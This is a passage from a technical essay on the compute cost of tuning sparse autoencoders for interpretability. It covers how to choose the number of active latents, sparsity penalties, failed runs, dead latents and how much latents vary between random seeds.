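Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, put a sparsity penalty back into TopK SAEs, which they trained on image models. They tested two penalties separately. One is an L1 penalty on the values that TopK is about to discard. It leaves the kept values almost unchanged and so avoids most of the usual shrinkage. The other is the ratio

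‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₂,

the sum of the values before selection divided by the length of the vector they form. Four equal values of 1 give a ratio of 4/2 = 2, while a single value of 4 gives 1, so this penalty favours a few strong latents over many weak ones. Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged.

Both penalties need a weight λ. Jacquier and colleagues chose it separately for each combination of two datasets, three image models, three values of k and two penalties, which makes 36 values. Each time, they took the λ that gave the most monosemantic latents without making the reconstruction worse. They measured a latent's monosemanticity by the similarity of the images that activate it. They also applied the penalty only after the first 10 of 50 passes through the data, so a form of warm-up came back along with λ.

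The chosen values vary widely, from 0.00008 to 0.001 for the L1 weight and from 0.0002 to 0.02 for the ratio. They don't seem to follow a simple rule. As k rose from 32 to 128 on the Open Images dataset, the best L1 weight rose from 0.0006 to 0.001 for one image model and fell from 0.001 to 0.0004 for another. If each search tried five values, choosing all 36 values would take 180 runs, compared with 18 for one plain TopK SAE per combination of dataset, model and k.

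This search is much like the old one, except that it is optional, because k still fixes L0 and setting λ to zero gives an ordinary TopK SAE. An L1 SAE can't be trained without choosing λ, and a bad choice can give an L0 of several thousand or kill most of the latents. The exact value of λ also seems to matter less here, since on Open Images with k = 64, the latents became more monosemantic over a broad range of λ.

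The benefit of the search varies by model. With the L1 penalty, average monosemanticity on ImageNet at k = 32 rose from 0.346 to 0.474 for one image model but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for another. The second gain is so small that many users would reasonably skip the search. A single value of λ for all combinations might have provided much of the benefit, but the chosen values varied widely, which gives some reason to doubt it.

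The penalties also reduced overfitting to k. When Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents than in training, error rose for the plain SAEs but stayed almost flat for the penalised ones. Raising k after training therefore doesn't help even with the penalties, so a researcher who wants the lower error that a larger k can give would still have to train another SAE.

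## How is the right number of active latents found?

TopK and BatchTopK let a researcher set L0 directly, but the researcher still has to decide what it should be. Bussmann and colleagues present direct control as a way to avoid "a costly hyperparameter sweep". That holds if any reasonable k will do, or if the researcher wants SAEs at several levels of sparsity anyway. If k has a correct value, finding it usually requires training SAEs at many values and comparing them.

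Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *Sparse but Wrong* argues that k has a correct value. It defines the true L0 as the average number of features present on a token, and argues that an SAE with a different L0 learns mixtures of features instead of individual features.

### Why a low k favours mixed latents

The paper's simplest example has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 1 when present. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of samples, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the remaining 20%. The true L0 is therefore 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. The SAE has two latents but a k of 1, so it has to leave something out whenever both features are present.

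The correct latents point along the two features. The alternative tilts latent 1 to combine features 1 and 2 in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4, giving it the direction (0.83, 0.55). The table shows the squared error in each case.

| Features present | Share of samples | Error with correct latents | Error with mixed latent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 40% | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both | 40% | 1 | 0.077 |
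| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent gives a larger error when feature 1 is alone but a much smaller one when both features are present, and its average error is less than half as large. Training lowers the error, so it moves the SAE away from the correct latents. The problem is worse than this example shows, because the example keeps latent 2 fixed at (0, 1). If latent 2 could move to (0.71, 0.71) while latent 1 stayed at (1, 0), the error would be zero on every sample.

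A second proof in the paper extends the argument to any number of perpendicular features. Take a correct SAE and tilt latent i slightly, by an amount ε, towards feature j. The average error then changes at the rate

slope at ε = 0: −2 × P × (average of mᵢ × mⱼ)

P is the probability that latent i is active while feature j is present but feature j's own latent is left out, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features on those samples. The tilt also adds error on other samples, but that added error grows only with ε², so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error. In the two-feature example, the slope is −0.8, and a tilt of 0.1 lowers the error from 0.4 to about 0.325. P is above zero for some pair of features whenever some samples contain more than k features.

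The proof predicts that a latent will take on a positive amount of any feature that TopK sometimes leaves out while the latent is active. In experiments with five features, though, latents took on a positive amount of positively correlated features, a negative amount of negatively correlated ones, and none of uncorrelated ones. The proof assumes an SAE without biases, which probably contributes to this difference. A bias can supply the average contribution of a missing feature, which would leave only the correlated part for the latents to supply.

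These experiments also show that the margin for error in L0 can be small. The true L0 was 2.0, and below 1.7 the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features.

### Fifty features and a true L0 of 11

The main toy model in *Sparse but Wrong* has 50 perpendicular features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

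To check whether training had failed at an L0 of 5, the researchers took the correct SAE, lowered its L0 to 5 and measured its error. The error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at 5. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance as the correct SAE. Training had therefore worked as intended, because the wrong latents gave a lower error than the correct ones at these L0s.

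This makes the sparsity–reconstruction frontier a less reliable way to choose between SAEs. When two SAEs have the same L0 and it is below the true L0, the one with lower reconstruction error may be mixing features more effectively. The blog post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* argues that the true L0 is the only valid one.

When L0 is too high, the SAE has more active latents than there are features, so it can reconstruct a sample perfectly in many ways, and the correct way has no lower loss than the others. The damage isn't always milder than when L0 is too low. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post with an earlier version of the argument, used 20 features, one of which was positively correlated with all the others. The true L0 was about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the shared feature into all its other latents. At 6, the latents were only slightly wrong,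 but at 8, most were completely broken.

### Measuring how similar the latents are

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure based on the decoder:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents

Here dᵢ and dⱼ are the directions of two latents. If the SAE has mixed the same feature into both, with weights γᵢ and γⱼ, their directions share a component, which raises their cosine by about γᵢ × γⱼ. Latents that each represent one feature should be closer to perpendicular, so the best L0 should be near the one where c_dec is lowest.

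In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when the researchers represented the features in 40 dimensions, where 50 features cannot all be perpendicular.

The measure needs no labels or text and very little compute. For an SAE with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, comparing every pair of latents takes about 5 trillion operations, or a tenth of a second at the speed of Karvonen's six-SAE example. Nearly all the compute goes into training the SAEs to be compared.

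It doesn't detect light mixing well. Pairs of random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average |cos| of about 0.017. If every latent contained the same feature with a weight of 0.3, typical pairs would have a cosine of about 0.09, which is easy to detect. With a weight of 0.1, the average |cos| would rise only to about 0.018.

### Tests on language models

The researchers then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE and three seeds at each L0 in the main figure. They compared c_dec with sparse probing, which trains a small classifier on a few of an SAE's latents to detect a property of a text. The classifier does well if one or a few latents track the property well. The benchmark has more than 100 such tasks and comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025).

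At layer 12, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200 to 250, and the decoder measure gave the same range. Probing also worked best at around 200 for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B. By contrast, most of the public SAEs the researchers found on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, have an L0 below 100, though there are exceptions, including some in the *SAEBench* suite.

If 200 is the right L0 for Gemma-2-2B, many published comparisons used values that were too low. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on this model at L0 values of 64 and below. BatchTopK might have learned better latents, or it might have been more effective at mixing features, and the error alone can't distinguish the two.

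The probing results don't depend on reconstruction error or the decoder measure, so they are good evidence that very low L0 values hurt. They are weaker evidence for a true L0, because a latent can help a classifier even if it doesn't match exactly one feature of the model, and SAEs don't clearly excel at probing. Kantamneni reports that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results in several applications, including identifying spurious correlations.

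### What a search over k costs

In the layer 12 search reported in an earlier version of *Sparse but Wrong*, the researchers trained an SAE at every L0 from 10 to 250 in steps of 10, then spaced the values more widely up to 2,500 to save compute. At 500 million tokens per SAE, the 25 values up to 250 take 12.5 billion tokens with one seed each and 37.5 billion with three. The values above 250 would add to both totals.

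The table shows the compute this takes, calculated with the same method as for Karvonen's example. Each token takes about 2 billion operations in the language model and 0.9 billion in an SAE of this width. The last three columns assume that all runs share one stored set of activations, which would occupy about 4.6 terabytes at 32-bit precision.

| Search | Runs | Tokens | Compute relative to one run | Time on an RTX 3090 | Price |
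|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 9 hours | $1.80 |
| 6 values, one seed | 6 | 3 billion | 2.6 | 23 hours | $4.70 |
| 25 values, one seed | 25 | 12.5 billion | 8.5 | 78 hours | $16 |
| 25 values, three seeds | 75 | 37.5 billion | 24 | 221 hours | $44 |

If every run generated its own activations, the largest search would cost about $140. That is affordable for a single layer of a small model, but the cost grows quickly. Testing 25 values at one of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would take 200 billion tokens at 8 billion per run (within the range *Gemma Scope* used). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers because they considered sweeps at every layer too expensive.

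How much of a TopK sweep counts as search cost depends on whether only one L0 is correct. A sweep over six values of k gives six usable SAEs if every L0 is equally valid, but one good SAE and five discarded ones if not. A researcher who believes in a correct L0 should therefore count most of the sweep the same way as rejected values of λ.

Training every SAE on the same number of tokens can also distort the search. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs over a range of widths and values of k, and found that those with a low k took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially when they were wide. In some of the sparsest SAEs, part of the dictionary never came into use. A low k can therefore look bad because the run was too short. Longer runs at those values would make the comparison fairer but require more compute.

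### Why one search may not be enough

The best L0 depends on width. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with only 25 latents can't represent every feature, so it does best to represent the 25 most common ones. On average, 7.6 of those are present in a sample, compared with 11 of the full 50. The researchers trained SAEs of this width at a range of L0 values and found that the latents were cleanest and c_dec was lowest near an L0 of 7.6. Some mixing remained even at that L0 because the SAE was too narrow.

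Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later synthetic benchmark fits this pattern. Its data has an L0 of 34, but for SAEs with a quarter as many latents as features, an L0 of 25 seemed to work well for most designs.

This makes it risky to search with small SAEs and apply the result to a large one. Gao and colleagues could do this for the learning rate because they had a rule for how it changes with width. *Sparse but Wrong* gives no such rule for k, and leaves how the best k depends on width, model size and layer to future work. The researchers also expect the best L0 to depend on the training text. The similar results at three layers of two small models are encouraging but cover too few cases to justify using 200 everywhere.

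A bad first guess at L0 can also be hard to correct. In the 50-feature model, the researchers started some SAEs at the wrong L0 and moved it steadily to 11 during training. Those that started too low never fully recovered, apparently because training had led them to a poor solution that small adjustments could not fix. A researcher who finds that k = 50 was too low may therefore need to train a new SAE at k = 200, because continuing from the old one could preserve some of its mixed latents.

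Starting with L0 too high seems safer than starting too low, and an automatic search during training would have to start above the best L0 and work down. The recipes of Anthropic and of He and colleagues already start high to prevent dead latents, and doing so may also protect against this kind of damage.

### Can a penalty find the right L0 by itself?

With TopK, the researcher fixes L0 by choosing k, whether or not that value is correct. In L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, L0 can adjust during training. In toy models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L1 SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights. SAEs trained with Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe did so too, though less consistently. If this also happened in language models, the penalty weight would need less exact tuning than k.

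The L1 penalty's cutoff of λ/2 suggests why L0 might settle. In the toy models, a feature is either absent or has a strength close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 moves the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5, but almost no feature strengths fall in that range, so L0 stays the same. Shrinkage still increases from 0.1 to 0.5, so λ affects reconstruction even where it doesn't affect L0.

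Features in a language model probably vary much more in strength, with no clear gap between weak and absent. In Anthropic's April 2024 results, L0 shows no sign of settling as λ increases. When λ rose from 2 to 10, L0 fell by a factor of 5 at one site and by a factor of 9 to 10 at the other two. The true L0 at those sites is unknown, and three values of λ could miss a narrow range where L0 stays flat, but a wide one should have been visible.

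The penalties that Bussmann and colleagues needed for JumpReLU are more mixed evidence. On Gemma 2 2B, halving L0 from 64 to 32 took a penalty five times as large, so a guess at the penalty that was off by a factor of five would have missed the target L0 by only a factor of two. On GPT-2 small, the same change took a penalty only 2.25 times as large. All these L0 values are well below 200, so they can't show whether L0 settles there.

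*Sparse but Wrong* contains the most direct test. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs did similarly badly at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at probing at high L0. The researchers suspect that each JumpReLU latent's threshold stays near its own best value even when the overall L0 is too high, which isn't possible in a BatchTopK SAE because all its latents share one threshold. In line with this, the JumpReLU thresholds varied more between latents as L0 rose.

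However, the paper doesn't plot L0 against the penalty weight for language models, so it doesn't show a range of weights that all lead to an L0 near 200. Some of the JumpReLU SAEs also reached a high L0, so the penalty didn't hold them near 200. The results support the narrower conclusion that setting L0 too high does less harm with JumpReLU than with BatchTopK. A researcher using Anthropic's recipe could aim somewhat high and skip part of the search, but would still have to avoid too strong a penalty and choose the recipe's other settings.

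### How precisely can anyone locate the best L0?

The decoder measure, c_dec, is better for ruling out low values of L0 than for identifying the best one. It is fairly flat from the correct L0 upwards, so its minimum can be hard to locate. An earlier version of the paper ranked how strongly the decoder's directions line up with the activations and used the value at a chosen rank as a related measure. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, probing results were best at the bend in this measure's curve, just above the L0 where it rose sharply. The minimum was at a higher L0, in a long shallow stretch of the curve, so finding the best L0 required judging where the bend was rather than taking the minimum.

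The best L0 may differ between latents. At an L0 of 750, the activations' projections onto most latents were even closer to zero than at 200, which suggests less mixing. But a second group of projections was unusually large. The researchers suspect that this L0 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

Even when the true features are known, the best L0 depends partly on which kind of error matters more. On the synthetic benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Raising L0 made the latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but give more false alarms.

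The argument also assumes that a model's features are directions that add up to its activations. If some features are curved or have several dimensions, counting the active ones becomes less meaningful. The proofs and toy models make this assumption, so they can't test it. The probing results don't rely on it, but they measure usefulness, so they can't confirm the count.

The SAE's purpose also matters. A reader of *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* agreed that there is a correct L0, but only if the goal is to recover the model's true features. Other uses, such as tracing a model's behaviour to its training data or spotting spurious correlations, may work well with an SAE that mixes some of those features. The reader also asked about models with a nearly endless number of ever rarer features. The reply was that this is a problem of width, because only a limited number of features should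 be active on any one input.

### Rival ways to choose

The same blog post tried to avoid the need for an exact L0 by adding two reconstruction losses, one computed with a low L0 and one with a high L0:

loss = L(k₁) + λ × L(k₂)

With a true L0 of 5, k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 8, an SAE trained with λ = 1 still mixed features, but one trained with λ = 20 recovered all of them. The researcher needs only a range that contains the true L0, but has to choose three numbers (k₁, k₂ and λ) instead of one. The true features were known in the toy model, so it was easy to see that 20 was a good value for λ.

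*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) proposes a different criterion, the number of bits needed to write down the latents' values. For an SAE with n latents, this is at most about

bits per token = L0 × (B + log₂ n)

Describing an SAE's active latents for one input takes L0 × (B + log₂ n) bits, where B is the number of bits for one activation value and log₂ n is the number needed to identify which of the n latents it belongs to. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the best is the one with the shortest description. With B = 7, an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100 needs 2,100 bits. Doubling the width adds one bit for each active latent, so it shortens the description only if L0 falls by more than 4.5%. In tests on images of handwritten digits, the description was shortest at an intermediate level of sparsity.

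*An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) used description length to choose the sparsity and the dictionary size before SAEs were applied to language models. It also counted the bits needed to describe the model itself.

Choosing an SAE by description length still requires a search over both L0 and width, because SAEs at different L0 values usually need different widths to reach the same error. Minimizing description length can also lead to an L0 different from that of the true features. In the two-feature example, latents along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reconstruct every sample perfectly with an average of 0.8 active latents, which takes 6.4 bits. The true features need 1.2 active latents and 9.6 bits, so the mixed dictionary is better by this criterion. The example is extreme, since feature 2 never appears alone and the strengths never vary, but it shows that the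 most compact description need not use the features that produced the data.

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to remove k. If the active latents' directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, the vector of latent values has the same length as the activation vector. Their top-AFA (approximate feature activation) design therefore adds latents, strongest first, until the two lengths roughly match. For an activation vector of length 5 and encoder values of 4, 3 and 0.5, it stops after two latents, because √(4² + 3²) = 5. If the activation vector had length 4 instead, it would stop after one.

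The theory gives little assurance at realistic widths. Their bound depends on ε × (n − 1), where ε is the largest cosine between any two latents' directions and n is the number of latents, and it limits how large the error can be only if this product is below 1. Their SAEs for GPT-2 had 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions. With that many directions, at least one pair must have a cosine of 0.035 or more, which makes the product more than 400. The lengths may still match fairly well in practice, but the bound doesn't explain why.

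In Lee and colleagues' experiments, top-AFA reconstructed activations better than TopK and BatchTopK at two of the three GPT-2 layers tested. However, *Sparse but Wrong* found reconstruction error misleading at low L0. The improvement also appeared only with an extra loss that brings the two lengths closer together. A weight of 1/32 on this loss worked well throughout, but other weights gave worse results than ordinary TopK, and Lee and colleagues could not explain why. Users of top-AFA no longer have to choose k, but they may have to tune this weight for a new model.

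## How much do failed and repeated runs add?

The later a failure shows in a training run, the more compute it wastes. The loss may diverge (rise without recovering) or turn into an invalid number in the first few thousand steps, and a researcher who is watching can stop the run at once. Many latents may die partway through. In other runs the loss looks healthy throughout, but the finished SAE has the wrong L0 or latents that nobody can interpret. Researchers sometimes need to repeat successful runs too, because they can't tell from a single SAE how much of a result depends on the seed.

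### The expected cost of one success

Suppose a full run costs C and fails with probability p, and a failed run has used a fraction f of its budget by the time the researcher stops it. If the researcher restarts after every failure, the expected cost E of getting one good SAE is

E = (1 − p) × C + p × (f × C + E).

The first term covers a success. The second covers a failure, which costs fC and puts the researcher back at the start. Solving for E gives

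E = C × (1 + fp / (1 − p)).

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.5, failures add about 21%. These values are illustrative, as are those in the table, which keeps p at 0.3 and varies only f, how far into a run the failure shows.

| Failure | f | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence near the start | 0.05 | 2% |
| Mass death of latents halfway through | 0.5 | 21% |
| Wrong L0 or poor latents at the end | 1 | 43% |

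The formula assumes that every restart has the same chance of success. That is reasonable if the random seed caused the failure, but if the learning rate was too high, a restart with the same settings will probably fail again. The researcher then has to look for a better setting, and the compute used by the failed run counts as part of that search.

Failures also disrupt the sharing of activations. In the earlier example of six SAEs with 16,384 latents each, suppose two fail halfway and succeed on the second attempt. Compute is again in units of 10¹⁷ operations.

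| Activations | No failures | Two failures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each run | 29.4 | 34.3 | 17% |
| Shared, not stored | 9.4 | 14.3 | 52% |
| Shared and stored | 9.4 | 10.3 | 10% |

Sharing without storage is still far cheaper than separate runs, even with a second pass through the language model for the two replacements.

### Nobody seems to have published a failure rate

SAE training appears to have no published failure rate, so p is a guess. Research on language models shows what measuring it would involve. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) repeated each experiment with 20 seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. In one example, two of four runs with identical setups diverged. One of the other two had a loss spike but recovered, so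 stopping runs at the first sign of trouble would have ended a good run.

Even 20 seeds give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. None of the runs on clean data diverged, but if the true failure rate were 14%, 20 runs in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time.

The evidence on failed SAE runs consists mostly of fixes. Gao and colleagues had to limit gradients on GPT-4 but not on GPT-2, so trial runs on a small model may give no warning of divergence on a large one. At large scale, their auxiliary loss also very occasionally returned an invalid number, which can ruin a run by spreading through the gradients into the parameters. They set the auxiliary loss to zero whenever this happened. For some of the largest runs, they also lowered a small constant in the optimiser as a precaution. They don't say how many runs they lost before finding these fixes.

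These precautions use little compute compared with what a failure at full scale would waste. If the training run for the SAE with 16 million latents had failed halfway, it would have wasted more SAE compute than 50 of the 42-run learning-rate sweeps described earlier. The run finished, but it stopped before convergence for lack of compute, so Gao and colleagues had to leave it out of their scaling law for converged SAEs. The SAE still served other purposes, so the run was not a complete failure.

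### Dead latents as partial failure

A run that ends with many dead latents has produced an SAE, but a narrower one than the researcher paid for. If a share d of n latents is dead, then

cost per living latent = C / (n × (1 − d)).

If a share d of the latents are dead, each living latent costs 1/(1 − d) times as much as it would if every latent survived. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the share of dead latents for three L1 SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The table compares them with two SAEs from Gao and colleagues.

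| SAE | Width | Dead | Living latents | Relative cost per living latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, smallest | 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 |
| Templeton and colleagues, middle | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| Templeton and colleagues, largest | 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 2.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, no countermeasures | 2 million | Up to 90% | 0.2 million or more | Up to 10 |
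| Gao and colleagues, largest, with countermeasures | 16 million | 7% | 15 million | 1.08 |

Widening an SAE can therefore yield fewer living latents per unit of compute. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only 4.3 times as many living ones. SAE compute grows with width times the number of steps, so if both SAEs were trained for the same number of steps, each additional living latent would have taken about twice as much compute as each living latent in the middle SAE.

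The auxiliary loss adds little compute compared with what dead latents waste. If it adds 10% to the compute and cuts the share of dead latents from 90% to 7%, the compute per live latent falls from 10 to about 1.2 times what it would be with no dead latents and no auxiliary loss. This estimate is rough because the 90% and 7% figures come from SAEs of different widths on different language models, and the encoder's starting values also helped reduce the share of dead latents.

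Dead latents waste a larger share of compute in wider autoencoders, because running the language model takes the same compute however many latents there are. With 90% of latents dead, they would account for about 17% of all compute in the example with 16,384 latents, but 84% in the one with 1,048,576. In the narrower example, the main loss is the missing latents, and a researcher who needs them has to do another run.

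Mass latent death is also hard to judge during a run. Gao and colleagues found that the number of dead latents spiked early in training, then generally fell if they used at least one countermeasure. Stopping at the spike would have discarded runs that were about to recover.

The usual countermeasures do not always keep latents active. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, using the auxiliary loss and starting values that Gao and colleagues recommend. The share of latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens was 97.3% at k = 64, 89.4% at k = 128 and 21.4% at k = 256.

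This test is much stricter than the usual limit of 10 million tokens, so many of the other latents were probably rarely active rather than dead. The result is still bad, because 256 latents are active per token and only about 1,750 account for nearly all activations. Each of those must fire on about 15% of tokens on average, and latents that fire this often are rarely easy to interpret. A k of 256 is also half the length of the model's activation vector, so k is a more likely cause than the seed.

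Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar at low L0. On their synthetic data, BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher values, despite the auxiliary loss. Because these latents still fired occasionally, the researchers suspected that training had settled into a poor solution.

### When one run cannot pick a winner

Repeats matter most when the difference between two SAEs is small. Part of the noise comes from the benchmarks themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* evaluated one fixed SAE five times with different seeds and worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

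smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation of the five scores

The noise was 0.008 on a score of 0.800 for a sparse-probing test with 113 datasets, and 0.086 on a score of 0.351 for one version of a test that removes latents to correct a biased classifier. A researcher can reduce this noise by evaluating the same SAE again, without more training.

Noise from training takes more compute to reduce. The same study trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on its own. The variants differed only in the number of nested parts. Training each with three seeds took 12 runs and 3.6 billion tokens in total. The variants could be told apart with confidence on only seven of 34 metrics, four of which measured reconstruction. On nine of the other 27, a different variant scored best for each seed.

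Nine out of 27 is 33%, which is close to what chance would give. If a metric ranked four variants at random, three seeds would produce three different winners 37.5% of the time. The comparison is loose because the metrics are related to each other, but on these tests a researcher would have learned almost nothing about which variant was best from a single run of each.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that getting past such noise takes many seeds, which is "often infeasibly expensive for LLM SAEs". Repeats take less compute on their own benchmark, which uses synthetic data. Its five seeds per L0, across five designs and seven levels of L0, would make 175 runs, or 44 to 58 hours on an H100. For most designs the spread between seeds was too small to see on their plots, so repeats also mattered less on synthetic data than on LLM SAEs.

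### Different seeds, different latents

Two SAEs can have nearly the same scores but contain different latents. An early check in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found training robust across two seeds. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared individual latents and found that they differed between SAEs trained on the same data.

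"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. It paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, for nine in total, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good explanations, so any single run probably misses interpretable features that another seed would have found.

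Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a more optimistic result, a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The two results differ less than they appear to, because 0.80 is the average cosine of all matched pairs, while Paulo and Belrose count the pairs above a cutoff. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the latents would not count as shared.

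Results also conflict on which design is more consistent. In a synthetic test with 16 features, Song and colleagues found that TopK recovered the true features far better than an L1 SAE (0.97 against 0.63), but Paulo and Belrose found the L1 design more consistent on GPT-2. In the synthetic test, the TopK SAE had as many latents as features, and its k equalled the true L0. Nobody knows the number of features or the true L0 for a language model, so the results on real activations are the better guide.

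The most thorough measurement supports Paulo and Belrose. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each on a billion tokens, and checked how often each latent reappeared in the other SAEs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if in at most 5%. The table compares designs at a similar L0. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction captures.

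| Design | L0 | Stable | Unstable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| TopK | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 52.3% | 9.7% | 0.892 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |

TopK and BatchTopK avoid the search for λ, but a user who cares about individual latents has more reason to repeat the run. Instability also increased with k, from 5.3% of TopK latents at k = 32 to 11.8% at k = 80. Longer training helps, but about 8% of latents were still unstable with ten times as many tokens.

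Whether unstable latents matter depends on what the SAE is for. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire, and the reconstruction hardly suffered. Unstable latents from different seeds also covered much the same region of activation space, so each run may have described that region using different directions. Someone who needs only a good reconstruction can probably ignore unstable latents, but they are a problem for anyone who labels latents one by one because, as Song and colleagues point out, inconsistent latents force researchers to repeat the labelling for every new SAE. Counts of training compute don't include this extra labelling.

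### The price of repeats

Repeated runs can share one set of activations. By the earlier figures, five seeds would cost 1.7 times as much as one for an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-2B, and 4.7 times as much for one with 1,048,576. Repeats of small SAEs are quite affordable. If Gerasimov and colleagues used GPT-2 small and shared the activations, training all 96 SAEs would take roughly 90 hours and $18 at the speed and price of Karvonen's example, though small matrices would make the actual time and cost higher. Five copies of Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, by contrast, would need 200 billion tokens of SAE training.

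Repeats also multiply the number of runs in any sweep. Four learning rates with five seeds each make 20 TopK runs, as many as Gao and colleagues' basic L1 grid needs with one seed. With five seeds, that grid would need 100 runs.

Large public releases therefore include few extra seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so the collection can't be used to measure how much its latents depend on the seed. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues added extra seeds to some groups of SAEs, but only for one combination of width and L0 per group.

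Shared starting values can also make a design look more consistent than it is. Archetypal SAEs anchor their latents to the data, and *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes their reported stability to shared starting values. Its own method, which ties each latent's encoder and decoder directions together, made both ReLU and TopK SAEs more consistent across seeds without adding a hyperparameter. Most of these studies also use the same data order for every run, which probably makes the results look a little more consistent, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge about their own.

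Lim and colleagues tried to identify stable latents without repeating the training run. They trained a classifier on six easily computed statistics of a single SAE, such as how close a latent's direction lies to its nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. Training the classifier still required three seeds, but a version trained on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models.

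On GPT-2 small, the classifier scored 41%, worse than chance. Rescaling the statistics to suit the new model raised this to 77%. The classifier also transferred poorly from short runs to long ones. When fitted to SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, it reached only 70% on SAEs trained on a billion, so a researcher can't save much by repeating only short trial runs.

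## Can the search be made cheaper?

Most of the compute in a sweep goes into runs that differ in a single number, such as λ or k. Some methods adjust that number during training, others train one SAE for several values of it, and others test values on small or short runs, but all of them add settings of their own.

### Adjusting λ during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed L1 and JumpReLU SAEs at chosen values of L0 for their synthetic benchmark. Instead of searching for λ before each run, they wrote a controller that multiplies λ by a number m and updates m after every training step:

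smoothed L0: s = 0.99 × (previous s) + 0.01 × (L0 of this batch)

smoothed rate: r = 0.95 × (previous r) + 0.05 × (change in s)

step: Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |s − target| / target)

new m = m × (1 + Δ) if s is above the target, m × (1 − Δ) if it is below

Smoothing keeps one unusual batch from moving λ. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the step can't exceed 0.0003 however far L0 is from the target. The factor g is normally 1, but it drops to 0.01 whenever the rate r shows that L0 is already moving towards the target. Because a change in λ takes time to affect L0, the controller would otherwise keep changing λ and overshoot. The value of m must stay between 0.01 and 100.

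The table shows how many steps the controller needs to double λ.

| L0 relative to target | L0 not approaching the target | L0 approaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2,300 | 231,000 |
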